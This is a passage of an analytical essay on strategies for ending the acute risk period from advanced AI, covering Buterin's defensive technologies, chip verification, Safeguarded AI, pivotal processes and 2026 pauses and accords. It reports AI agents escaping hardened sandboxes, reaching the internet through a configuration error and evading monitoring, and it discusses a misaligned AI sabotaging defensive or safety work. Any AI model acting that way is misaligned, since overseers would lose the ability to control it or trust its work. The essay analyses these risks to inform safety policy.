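Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most security experts. He expects that developers will eventually run excellent bug-finding agents on every program before releasing it, leaving attackers little to exploit. Part of his evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence because he took it from a chatbot's survey. His better argument, addressed to people who expect superintelligence, is that if a hundred million superintelligent copies could not write secure code for the few systems that keep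 people alive, superintelligence must be much weaker than they think. But this shows only that secure code is possible, and an attack may come before anyone has written it.

### Air, sewage and masks

Protection against pandemics relies on making each infected person infect fewer others. Epidemiologists call the average number $R_0$ when nobody is immune yet, and a disease dies out if measures push the number below 1. Buterin estimates that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing and isolation by 3, and a modest boost to people's immune defences by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give

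$$4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18$$

He thinks a 10- to 20-fold reduction would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Measles usually has an $R_0$ of 12 to 18, so a 10-fold reduction would be too small across that range, and an 18-fold reduction would only just be enough at the top of it.

Air can be cleaned by ventilation, by filters, or by lamps that give off far-ultraviolet light, which damages viruses but hardly penetrates human skin. These measures work only where somebody installs them. If half of all infections happen in rooms without them, the factor of 4 falls to

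$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/4} = 1.6$$

and the total falls from 18 to about 7. Measles with an $R_0$ of 15 would then still spread, with each case infecting about two people.

Early detection matters most against a weapon designed to spread quietly. Ordinary PCR tests find only viruses whose genetic sequence people already know. Sequencing machines can instead read all the genetic material in sewage or air and flag an unfamiliar sequence that is becoming more common. An infection that started with 100 people and doubled every three days would reach all eight billion people in about 79 days. If sequencing raised the alarm when one person in 10,000 was infected, it would do so around day 39, leaving 40 days. Buterin hopes that people around the world could have a vaccine within a month of a pandemic's start, so even on his schedule there would be little time to spare. Good masks could protect people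 in the meantime if they already had them.

An overseer could approve nearly all of these defensive technologies. She can measure how many microbes survive under a germicidal lamp, and how much ozone it produces, before anyone sits beneath it. Masks and filters are even easier to check. She would have to be more careful with drugs that strengthen the immune system, because harm might take years to appear, but doctors already run trials to look for such harm.

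Most of the equipment exists in some form. Lamps and good filters are on sale, and many cities test their sewage for known diseases, but few buildings have enough clean air to stop an epidemic. Buterin concedes that his arguments do not cover mirror life, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. They also do not cover the mosquito-sized killer drones in the scenario.

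### Chips that need permission

Verification hardware would help states check whether others are keeping an agreement on AI. In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests building a small trusted chip into industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every machine, so the bodies could not let one country continue while stopping another.

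A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server would send it a random number, and the chip would sign the number and send it back. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would mean the signal had travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An inspector could use this to discover that chips sold to a company in one country were running on another continent.

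People would have to trust that the chips contained nothing else. Buterin mentions IRIS, a project that shines infrared light through the back of a chip and photographs the circuits inside. This can reveal a swapped component, but it can't show every transistor. He would prefer factories designed from the start to let outsiders verify each stage. Officials would approve such a scheme openly, and engineers from rival countries could check its design step by step with an AI agent's help, but they would find it much harder to be sure that no factory had made secret changes.

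Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of 100,000 chips had a disabled lock, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only ten had a disabled lock, the same sample would probably miss them all, but ten chips would take years to train a powerful model. Being able to miss a few chips safely is an unusual advantage, since most defences fail badly if a few weak points remain.

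Weekly signatures are still only a proposal, and developers have already installed a great many chips without such a lock. The scheme is the only one of the four families that acts directly on the building of a dangerous AI, and Buterin intends it only to gain a year or two. He also worries that armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster, will demand an exemption.

### Proofs about plans

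The fourth family would protect people from the AI systems they choose to use. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research, began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. The programme grew out of ideas that its first director, David Dalrymple, had called the Open Agency Architecture. *My techno-optimism* describes that proposal as similar to Drexler's open agencies, with people giving feedback between the separate parts of an AI.

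Suppose the task is to run an electricity grid. Experts write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety requirement, such as a limit on how often the power may fail. An AI then produces a plan and a proof that the plan meets the requirement in the model. A simple program checks the proof, and a "gatekeeper" lets the plan run only if the proof is valid. If the grid behaves in a way the model does not allow for, the gatekeeper switches to a cruder controller that people already trust.

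With this method, the overseer judges the model and the requirement instead of the plan. The plan can be as strange as AlphaGo's move 37, as long as its proof holds. The method might therefore permit plans that an approval-bounded agent would never learn, without anyone having to trust them blindly.

The proof is only as good as the model, though. Suppose it shows that the chance of disaster is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall risk could then be as high as

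$$0.000001 + 0.01 \approx 1\%$$

so nearly all the danger lies in what the proof does not cover. A model of air conditioners from the 1930s would have said nothing about the ozone layer, and a proof based on it would have approved chlorofluorocarbons.

Grids and factories are good candidates for Safeguarded AI because engineers have modelled them for decades. Nobody has a comparable model of what self-copying machines would do outdoors, or of how rival governments would respond to an attack. Safeguarded AI is still a research programme, and a developer who didn't want a gatekeeper could build an AI without one.

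| Family | Threat it meets | What an overseer can check | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | Break-ins through flaws in programs | Specifications, and patches one at a time | A few verified systems; automatic patches still need review |
| Pandemic protection | Diseases that spread through the air | Lamps, filters and masks by measurement; drugs by trials | Most tools exist but are not widespread |
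| Verification hardware | Secret or forbidden AI training | The design, and samples of the chips | Proposals and early inspection methods |
| Safeguarded AI | Harm from an AI that people put in charge of something they can model | The model and the requirement, instead of the plan | Research |

### From invention to use

A defensive technology protects people only once it is installed. If a hospital takes 60 days to test a patch and apply it to all its machines, an AI that writes the patch in 45 minutes instead of a week shortens the total wait from 67 days to about 60. Axios notes that organisations often need a lot of time to work out which programs they are running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools, but there are no standard ways of assuring the quality of AI tools. Attackers can use less reliable tools because they can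 try again when one fails.

Yudkowsky doubts that people will prepare in time. In the discussion of Buterin's reply, he asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions encouraged by other AI systems, and why nobody had built one beforehand. One gap like this proves little, but Buterin's historical examples raise a similar worry. He points out that people cleaned up London's smog and are repairing the ozone layer. Both efforts began only after years of damage, and a first attack by a superintelligence might leave nobody to make repairs.

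Many protective tools can also help an attacker. A program that finds flaws is equally useful to someone who wants to exploit them, and attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then exploit it on machines that nobody has updated. DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to release their systems to the public, partly so that the maintainers of important software could use them, but criminals can download them too. Vaccine research can involve detailed knowledge of what makes a virus dangerous. Attackers would also be tempted to steal the power to switch off most of the world's AI chips.

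Developers can reduce this problem by giving defenders strong models before attackers have them. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would use its Daybreak programme to expand access and loosen those restrictions. A three-month head start could be very useful to a company that repairs its software within days. It would help the hospital much less, because the hospital would spend two of those months installing the first patch. The head start also lasts only until someone releases an equally capable model without restrictions.

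Buterin instead fears a world in which one actor gets far ahead, so he wants strong models to spread widely enough that everyone else can defend themselves. Kokotajlo, who disagrees with him about much else, accepts that keeping models closed has become riskier. Wide access conflicts with giving defenders early access, and which is better depends on whether the most likely attacker is a criminal using someone else's model or the leading AI itself.

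### Ten systems left open

The main objection to defensive technology is that each measure blocks one kind of attack and none of them, apart from the controls on chips, stops anyone from building a lethal AI. A developer can train one on computers that it owns, however well everyone else has secured theirs. The AI could then look for whatever the defenders had missed. Suppose that a country has 10,000 important computer systems and secures 99.9% of them. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but

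$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10$$

systems would remain open, and an attacker may need only one.

Defenders can reply that the attacker has to find those ten first. If it picks systems at random, each attempt has one chance in a thousand of succeeding. Suppose that each failed attempt also carries a 1% chance that defenders notice the attacker and shut it down. It then has only about a 9% chance of getting in before they catch it:

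$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 9\%$$

The 9,990 repairs still have value even though ten systems remain open, because the first attack would have succeeded if nobody had secured anything.

This calculation favours the defenders because it assumes that the attacker guesses and tries one system at a time. A more capable attacker could work out which systems were open from public clues, such as the age of their software, or make copies of itself and try all 10,000 at once. It might also find a kind of flaw that the defenders had never considered, and then many of the "secured" systems would have been open all along. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, raised this last objection to Buterin's whole argument. He thinks a superintelligence would probably have a better way to kill people than any they could list.

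The harm also depends on which systems remain open to attack. Through ten open systems at bakeries, an attacker can ruin a morning's bread, but if one of the ten instead controls a laboratory that makes DNA to order, the attacker might be able to start a pandemic. Filters and masks would then have to limit the damage. Defenders can secure the laboratory first and keep its most dangerous equipment off the network. Several imperfect layers of defense can protect people quite well if they fail for unrelated reasons, though one clever attacker might plan around all of them.

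Defences also give people more time. If better security made an attacker spend two years on a job that would have taken two months, people could use the extra time to finish alignment research or negotiate. Christiano regards technologies that protect people from particular dangers as a stopgap of this kind, to be followed by laws and stronger agreements. On that view, defensive technologies do not satisfy premise 1 by themselves, but they may allow something else to satisfy it.

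### Who builds the defences

Buterin's argument depends on someone other than the attacker being good at building defences. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, his comments on Buterin's reply, Kokotajlo (2025) objects that this would not be true in his scenario, because the developers trust their misaligned AI and would ask it to invent the protective technology. The AI could run many impressive defensive projects and leave out, or do badly, the few that would have stopped it.

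Tom Davidson, another participant, suggested that the developers test the AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts draw up a separate list. If the experts thought of an excellent project that the AI had missed, the developers would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubted that the developers would agree on what the omission meant. He compared them to outsiders who see that an AI company has not adopted the reforms they consider most important. Those outsiders may disapprove, but they rarely all conclude that the company is malicious. He accepted that the outcome might differ if everyone at the company developing the AI distrusted it.

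The test would work best for defences limited by labour. Experts can already list the buildings that need filters and the programs that need proofs, so they would notice if an AI neglected them, but not if it failed to suggest an idea that no expert had thought of.

An approval-bounded agent would be a better source of defences than the AI in Kokotajlo's scenario. Training would not reward it for hiding a weakness that became useful years later, although it also would not lose approval for a weakness the overseer missed. Such an agent would probably be less capable than the leading AI, so much depends on how far behind the defenders can safely be. Kokotajlo expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months, and he fears a six-month lag would be fatal. Davidson replied that six months seems fine when both a takeover and the defences against it require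 physical construction that takes years.

Buterin's approach is most plausible if Davidson is right about that. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said the worst case for his approach is that someone makes a sudden leap, perhaps in nanotechnology or AI design. They could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else, and would "take over everything" before the defenders had finished installing their filters.

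## Many modest contributions in place of one decisive act

Each of Buterin's filters and patches would help a little, and he hopes that together they would be enough. Christiano hopes for something similar from AI systems in general, which is why he rejects premise 1, that the acute risk period ends only if someone does something very large. The world may have to change a great deal, but that change could be the sum of millions of ordinary jobs.

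Relying on many modest contributions would also weaken premise 2, which says that the large accomplishment takes plans people could not devise. Small jobs can add up without an overall plan. An overseer would only have to recognise the merit of each job, and approval-bounded agents could do many of them. However, nobody would have approved the combined result either, and many individually sensible decisions might still leave the world about as dangerous as before.

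### Ordinary work by trustworthy machines

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano names three ways aligned systems could reduce the danger from unaligned ones. They could advance alignment research, as AI systems have begun to do. They could also demonstrate the danger convincingly. A minister may learn more from watching a model copy itself out of a test computer than from any report. Finally, they could use up the "free energy" that might otherwise let an unaligned AI grow explosively.

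Free energy here means easy gains that nobody has taken yet. Suppose a rogue AI could keep a million companies' accounts for a tenth of the usual price. It could earn a fortune within weeks and spend it on computers if no other AI offered the service, but it would earn very little if aligned systems already kept the accounts cheaply. Similarly, badly secured computers are worth less to a rogue AI once other systems have found and repaired them.

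Christiano gave a longer list in a discussion with Bensinger. He wants aligned AI to run factories, write software and manage armed forces about as well as unaligned AI would, so that people could compete with a smaller group that used unaligned AI freely. He also wants it to help negotiate and enforce agreements between AI companies, make policy, and forecast the risks of new technology.

Yudkowsky often presses people to say exactly what their AI would do. Christiano thinks an honest answer for 2030 would be nearly as complicated as a description of everything people did in 2020. His view is reasonable, but it makes his alternative hard to check. One participant in a related discussion complained that many vague plans sound helpful but would not end the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them.

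A critic of the term "pivotal act" argued that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. Bensinger objected that such general lessons are weak evidence about something as new as AGI. The critic then used nuclear power as an example. Soldiers could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but engineers make power stations safe mainly by adding many layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to the next. The example favours the critic, though, because engineers could study many smaller reactor faults before designing the next reactor.

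Christiano's second contribution, demonstrating the danger, may come late. He doesn't expect a strong consensus that AI is catastrophically risky until AI already poses a meaningful risk of destroying humanity each year.

### Pivotal processes and defence systems

Critch objects to laboratories planning pivotal acts, but he still thinks humanity needs a large change of direction. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he separates the result from the way people reach it. His example is an "AI immune system", which would involve making the whole internet much more secure and building a network of devices that can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this system on everyone, that would be a pivotal act, but if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it, Critch would call it a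 pivotal process.

A process can happen piece by piece, with each government deciding only about the devices on its own territory. An overseer would find that easier to approve than a plan to install the devices everywhere. Critch claims that such a process is safer and more practical than one institution acting alone, but he does not predict that it will succeed.

Yudkowsky objected, asking who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen burning GPUs as his example to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that Critch's sounded milder only because it was vague. This is a good objection to the immune system, which would need force wherever a government refused to join. It is weaker against contributions that work without everyone's cooperation, such as repairing software.

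The devices would also make mistakes. If the network monitored a billion computers and wrongly identified one in ten million as a rogue each year, it would disable about 100 harmless computers a year, some of them perhaps in the military bases of a nuclear power. Other participants doubted that anyone could secure the network itself. Engineers can make a satellite's computer very hard to hack by giving it one fixed program, but a system that recognises rogue AI needs regular updates and a lot of outside information.

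The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who agrees with Yudkowsky more often than Christiano does, also dislikes the phrase "pivotal act". She prefers "AI defense system", which leaves open what form the protection takes and who provides it. The term still implies that someone must build an aligned AI capable enough to help with the defence. On this view, an approval-bounded agent would be useful if it could provide that help, even if it could never melt GPUs.

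### A pivotal act by a thousand cuts

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes how modest contributions might build on one another. He says people need to get better at making AI systems safe, at judging how dangerous the next system will be, and at holding back development when necessary. AI can help with all three, for example by running safety tests, forecasting risks, and designing ways to verify agreements. If it does, people can safely use a more capable AI, which can then help more.

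This feedback loop competes with another, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. Carlsmith wants the first to outpace or restrain the second. He expects disaster by default if AI does most of the capabilities work while people do most of the safety work, at least if alignment is hard and nobody slows down for long. The improvements could come from a very large number of people and machines, in what he calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

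Carlsmith's plan depends on a "sweet spot", a stage at which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but still has no way to disempower humanity. This resembles the window in which Yudkowsky says there are no weak pivotal acts. But a weak pivotal act would have to end the acute risk period by itself, whereas an AI in the sweet spot only has to be safe and very useful, so the sweet spot could exist even if Yudkowsky is right. Carlsmith isn't sure that it does, or that people could stay in it for long.

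His main worries about automated alignment research are familiar: people may be unable to judge an AI's safety work, the AI may sabotage it, and any AI able to help may already be able to take over. Training on approval would remove one motive for sabotage, but it would not make the work easier to judge.

The abilities needed for safety work may also arrive later than those needed to speed up AI research, and companies may spend too little on safety. Wentworth pointed out in the comments that Carlsmith's simple model covers one developer's ability to keep its AI safe, but humanity's survival depends on every developer's. Even if one company ran the safety loop perfectly, another might never have started it.

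Carlsmith also doubts that consuming free energy is the best use of safety researchers' time. His disagreement with Christiano here is small, because companies will probably put AI to work in the economy without encouragement.

### Halving the risk more than once

An example with invented rates shows how much modest measures have to achieve. Suppose that in every year there is a 5% chance that someone builds an AI that destroys humanity. The chance of disaster within 20 years is then

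$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

If better security and laws halve the yearly risk once, the chance over 20 years falls to about 40%. This is a great improvement, but the remaining risk recurs every year, so the chance over a century is still about 92%.

Suppose instead that the yearly risk starts at 5% and people halve it every two years. The chance over 20 years is then

$$1 - \prod_{k=0}^{9}\left(1 - \frac{0.05}{2^k}\right)^2 \approx 18\%$$

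and it hardly increases afterwards, however long people wait.

| Yearly risk | Disaster within 20 years | Disaster eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 64% | Almost certain |
| Always 2.5% | 40% | Almost certain |
| Starts at 5%, halves every five years | 38% | 40% |
| Starts at 5%, halves every two years | 18% | 18% |

So modest measures end the acute risk period only if they keep compounding, and it matters how soon they begin. In the last case, about 14 of the 18 percentage points come from the first four years.

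The figures also hold only if nothing else makes the world more dangerous. If AI progress alone would double the yearly risk every two years, measures that halve it every two years only keep it at 5%, and the risk over 20 years is again 64%.

The same figures help explain why some people prefer a risky act to a gradual process. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky saying he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with slightly less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. If that many deaths also count as a disaster, the gamble is better than a 64% chance of disaster and much worse than an 18% chance. Someone who expects modest measures to compound should refuse it, but someone who expects them to stall has a reason to accept if the act would end the danger.

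### When one attack is enough

Bensinger doubted that aligned systems would protect people even if they were as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones. He said equal ability is not enough if attackers have the advantage. For example, an attacker needs to release an engineered disease only once, while an equally capable defender has to make a vaccine and get it to billions of people. He therefore thought people would still need a pivotal act immediately.

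Christiano answered that this advantage would grow gradually, as it does with terrorism, and that people would respond with better defences, then treaties, and eventually perhaps a strong world government. He thought a great deal of thinking and acting would happen before these problems arose, even if few calendar years passed. If AI systems did ten years' worth of work in each calendar year, two years would bring two decades of progress on defences and diplomacy.

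This is plausible for research done entirely on computers. But installing air filters takes workers and ventilation ducts, and governments may need months to trust a treaty that AI systems draft in an afternoon. Attackers would also benefit from the extra thinking.

Gradual measures would also fail if one AI suddenly became far more powerful than all the others. Aligned systems that ran most factories well would not help unless one of them could keep up with the jump. Christiano thinks such a jump is unlikely, because he expects AI to improve itself through ordinary research and to get better at this slowly. He agrees that the world could go from feeling AI's first large effects to being unrecognisable within years, possibly months.

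Kosoy suggested a way for progress to speed up abruptly even if ability never jumps. She imagines two kinds of AI, one that helps research in ordinary ways, such as writing code, and one designed specifically to improve itself. With invented numbers, their abilities after $t$ years might be

$$\frac{10}{20-t} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2}{10-t}$$

The second kind starts well behind the first, at 0.2 against 0.5, so few people pay it much attention. Both reach 0.8 after seven and a half years. The second kind then takes the lead, and the best AI improves five times as fast as it did the day before. The time left until its ability becomes infinite in the formula falls from twelve and a half years to two and a half. People who had planned a decade of modest measures would have to finish them in a quarter of the time.

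If progress is gradual, though, pivotal acts also become harder. One participant noted that slightly weaker AI systems would already have taken the easy opportunities, so even an AI built for a single decisive act would need to compete with the others.

The researcher Seth Herd worries about what happens if alignment succeeds. He expects the first AGIs to obey whoever is in charge of them. If nobody performs a pivotal act, he thinks more and more people will own an AGI that can improve itself, and eventually one of them will tell it to hide, grow stronger and take over. Each owner knows that the others could do this, so each has a reason to strike first. If every owner has an independent 1% chance of attacking each year, the yearly chance of an attack is about 5% with five owners and about 63% with a hundred.

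One reply found a tension in this argument. If the first attack reliably wins, a well-meaning owner could use it to prevent all other attacks, so a pivotal act would be fairly easy. If a pivotal act is difficult, attacking first should be less tempting. The answer was that an attack might succeed only with terrible consequences, so decent people would hold off until someone worse went ahead. Another critic thought biology was the only field where attackers have such a large advantage.

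Herd concluded that a handful of governments might survive in this situation for a while, but not indefinitely. Training on approval would not solve the problem, because an owner who wanted to attack would approve the steps. It might rule out some attacks that the owner could not understand, but simpler attacks could be deadly enough.

### Keeping up with rivals who skip approval

Christiano's alternative requires a wider range of abilities from approval-bounded agents than a single pivotal act would. They have to be about as good as unaligned systems at nearly everything that gives people power, rather than good at one act.

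Agents limited to what their overseers approve might manage this in much of the economy. A factory manager can understand why an agent wants to reorder a production line, and people already insist on understanding decisions about medicines and aircraft. The agents would be at a greater disadvantage in finance or war, where a rival trained on results could use strategies that no overseer would approve. MONA's experiments are little help in estimating this disadvantage, because the agents in them gave up only bad strategies.

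Christiano imagines a larger group withstanding a smaller one, so people would not have to win with equal numbers. If careful developers controlled 80% of all AI systems and their rivals controlled 20%, the careful group could be half as effective per system and still be twice as strong overall.

A difference in growth would be more dangerous. If the careful group's resources grow by 30% a year and the rivals' by 50%, the careful group's fourfold lead disappears in $n$ years, where

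$$4 \times \left(\frac{1.3}{1.5}\right)^n = 1$$

This gives $n \approx 9.7$, so the rivals catch up in a little under ten years. The careful group could use that time to agree on rules that limit the rivals' growth. Kosoy argues more generally that the more an alignment method reduces an AI's abilities, the more heavily people have to rely on government policy and good sense to stop those who do not use it.

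### What people managed in 2026

In 2026, AI companies and governments showed that they could slow some work without waiting for a more capable AI. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the website Hugging Face in July. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

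OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet on 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted less than two weeks.

OpenAI needed no new technology to pause development, but it used its strongest models to improve its security before resuming. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that teams of AI agents trying to break out escaped from hardened virtual machines, discovered new routes to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's approach is a small example of what Carlsmith recommends, since the company held back development and used AI to make the next stage safer. An overseer can easily confirm an escape route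 by trying it, but cannot tell whether the agents reported every route they found.

Two outside evaluators, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, also said in October that agents could have used one flaw in OpenAI's internal system to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this.

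Carlsmith thinks that if people can hold back only for a limited time, they should do so when AI can make the best use of the delay. He also sees value in stopping earlier, because it gives people practice and makes later pauses easier. He says people are right to distrust anyone who races toward danger while promising to stop at the last second. The pauses of 2026 provided some practice, but they also show how little time a company gains when it stops alone to fix a particular problem and decides for itself when to resume.

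At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The companies did agree to deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, they are to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how they will monitor whether their models access computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a board committee at each company should also have met by then to review compliance. These are modest contributions of the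 kind Christiano has in mind, and they would compound if each year's audits led to stricter standards. But none of them limits how capable the next model may be.

The United States and China also began to cooperate. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they agreed in September to hold talks by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims of the dialogue that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and warning each other directly of serious incidents. After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI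 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A direct warning could prevent a war over an accident, and shared tests might help both countries notice a dangerous model sooner, but neither measure would stop a company from building one. The two governments also continued to compete. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the summit, and that China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly meeting of about an hour that left the larger disputes over AI chips unresolved. The restrictions may slow China's developers, but they also make it harder for China to trust an American proposal that both countries slow down.
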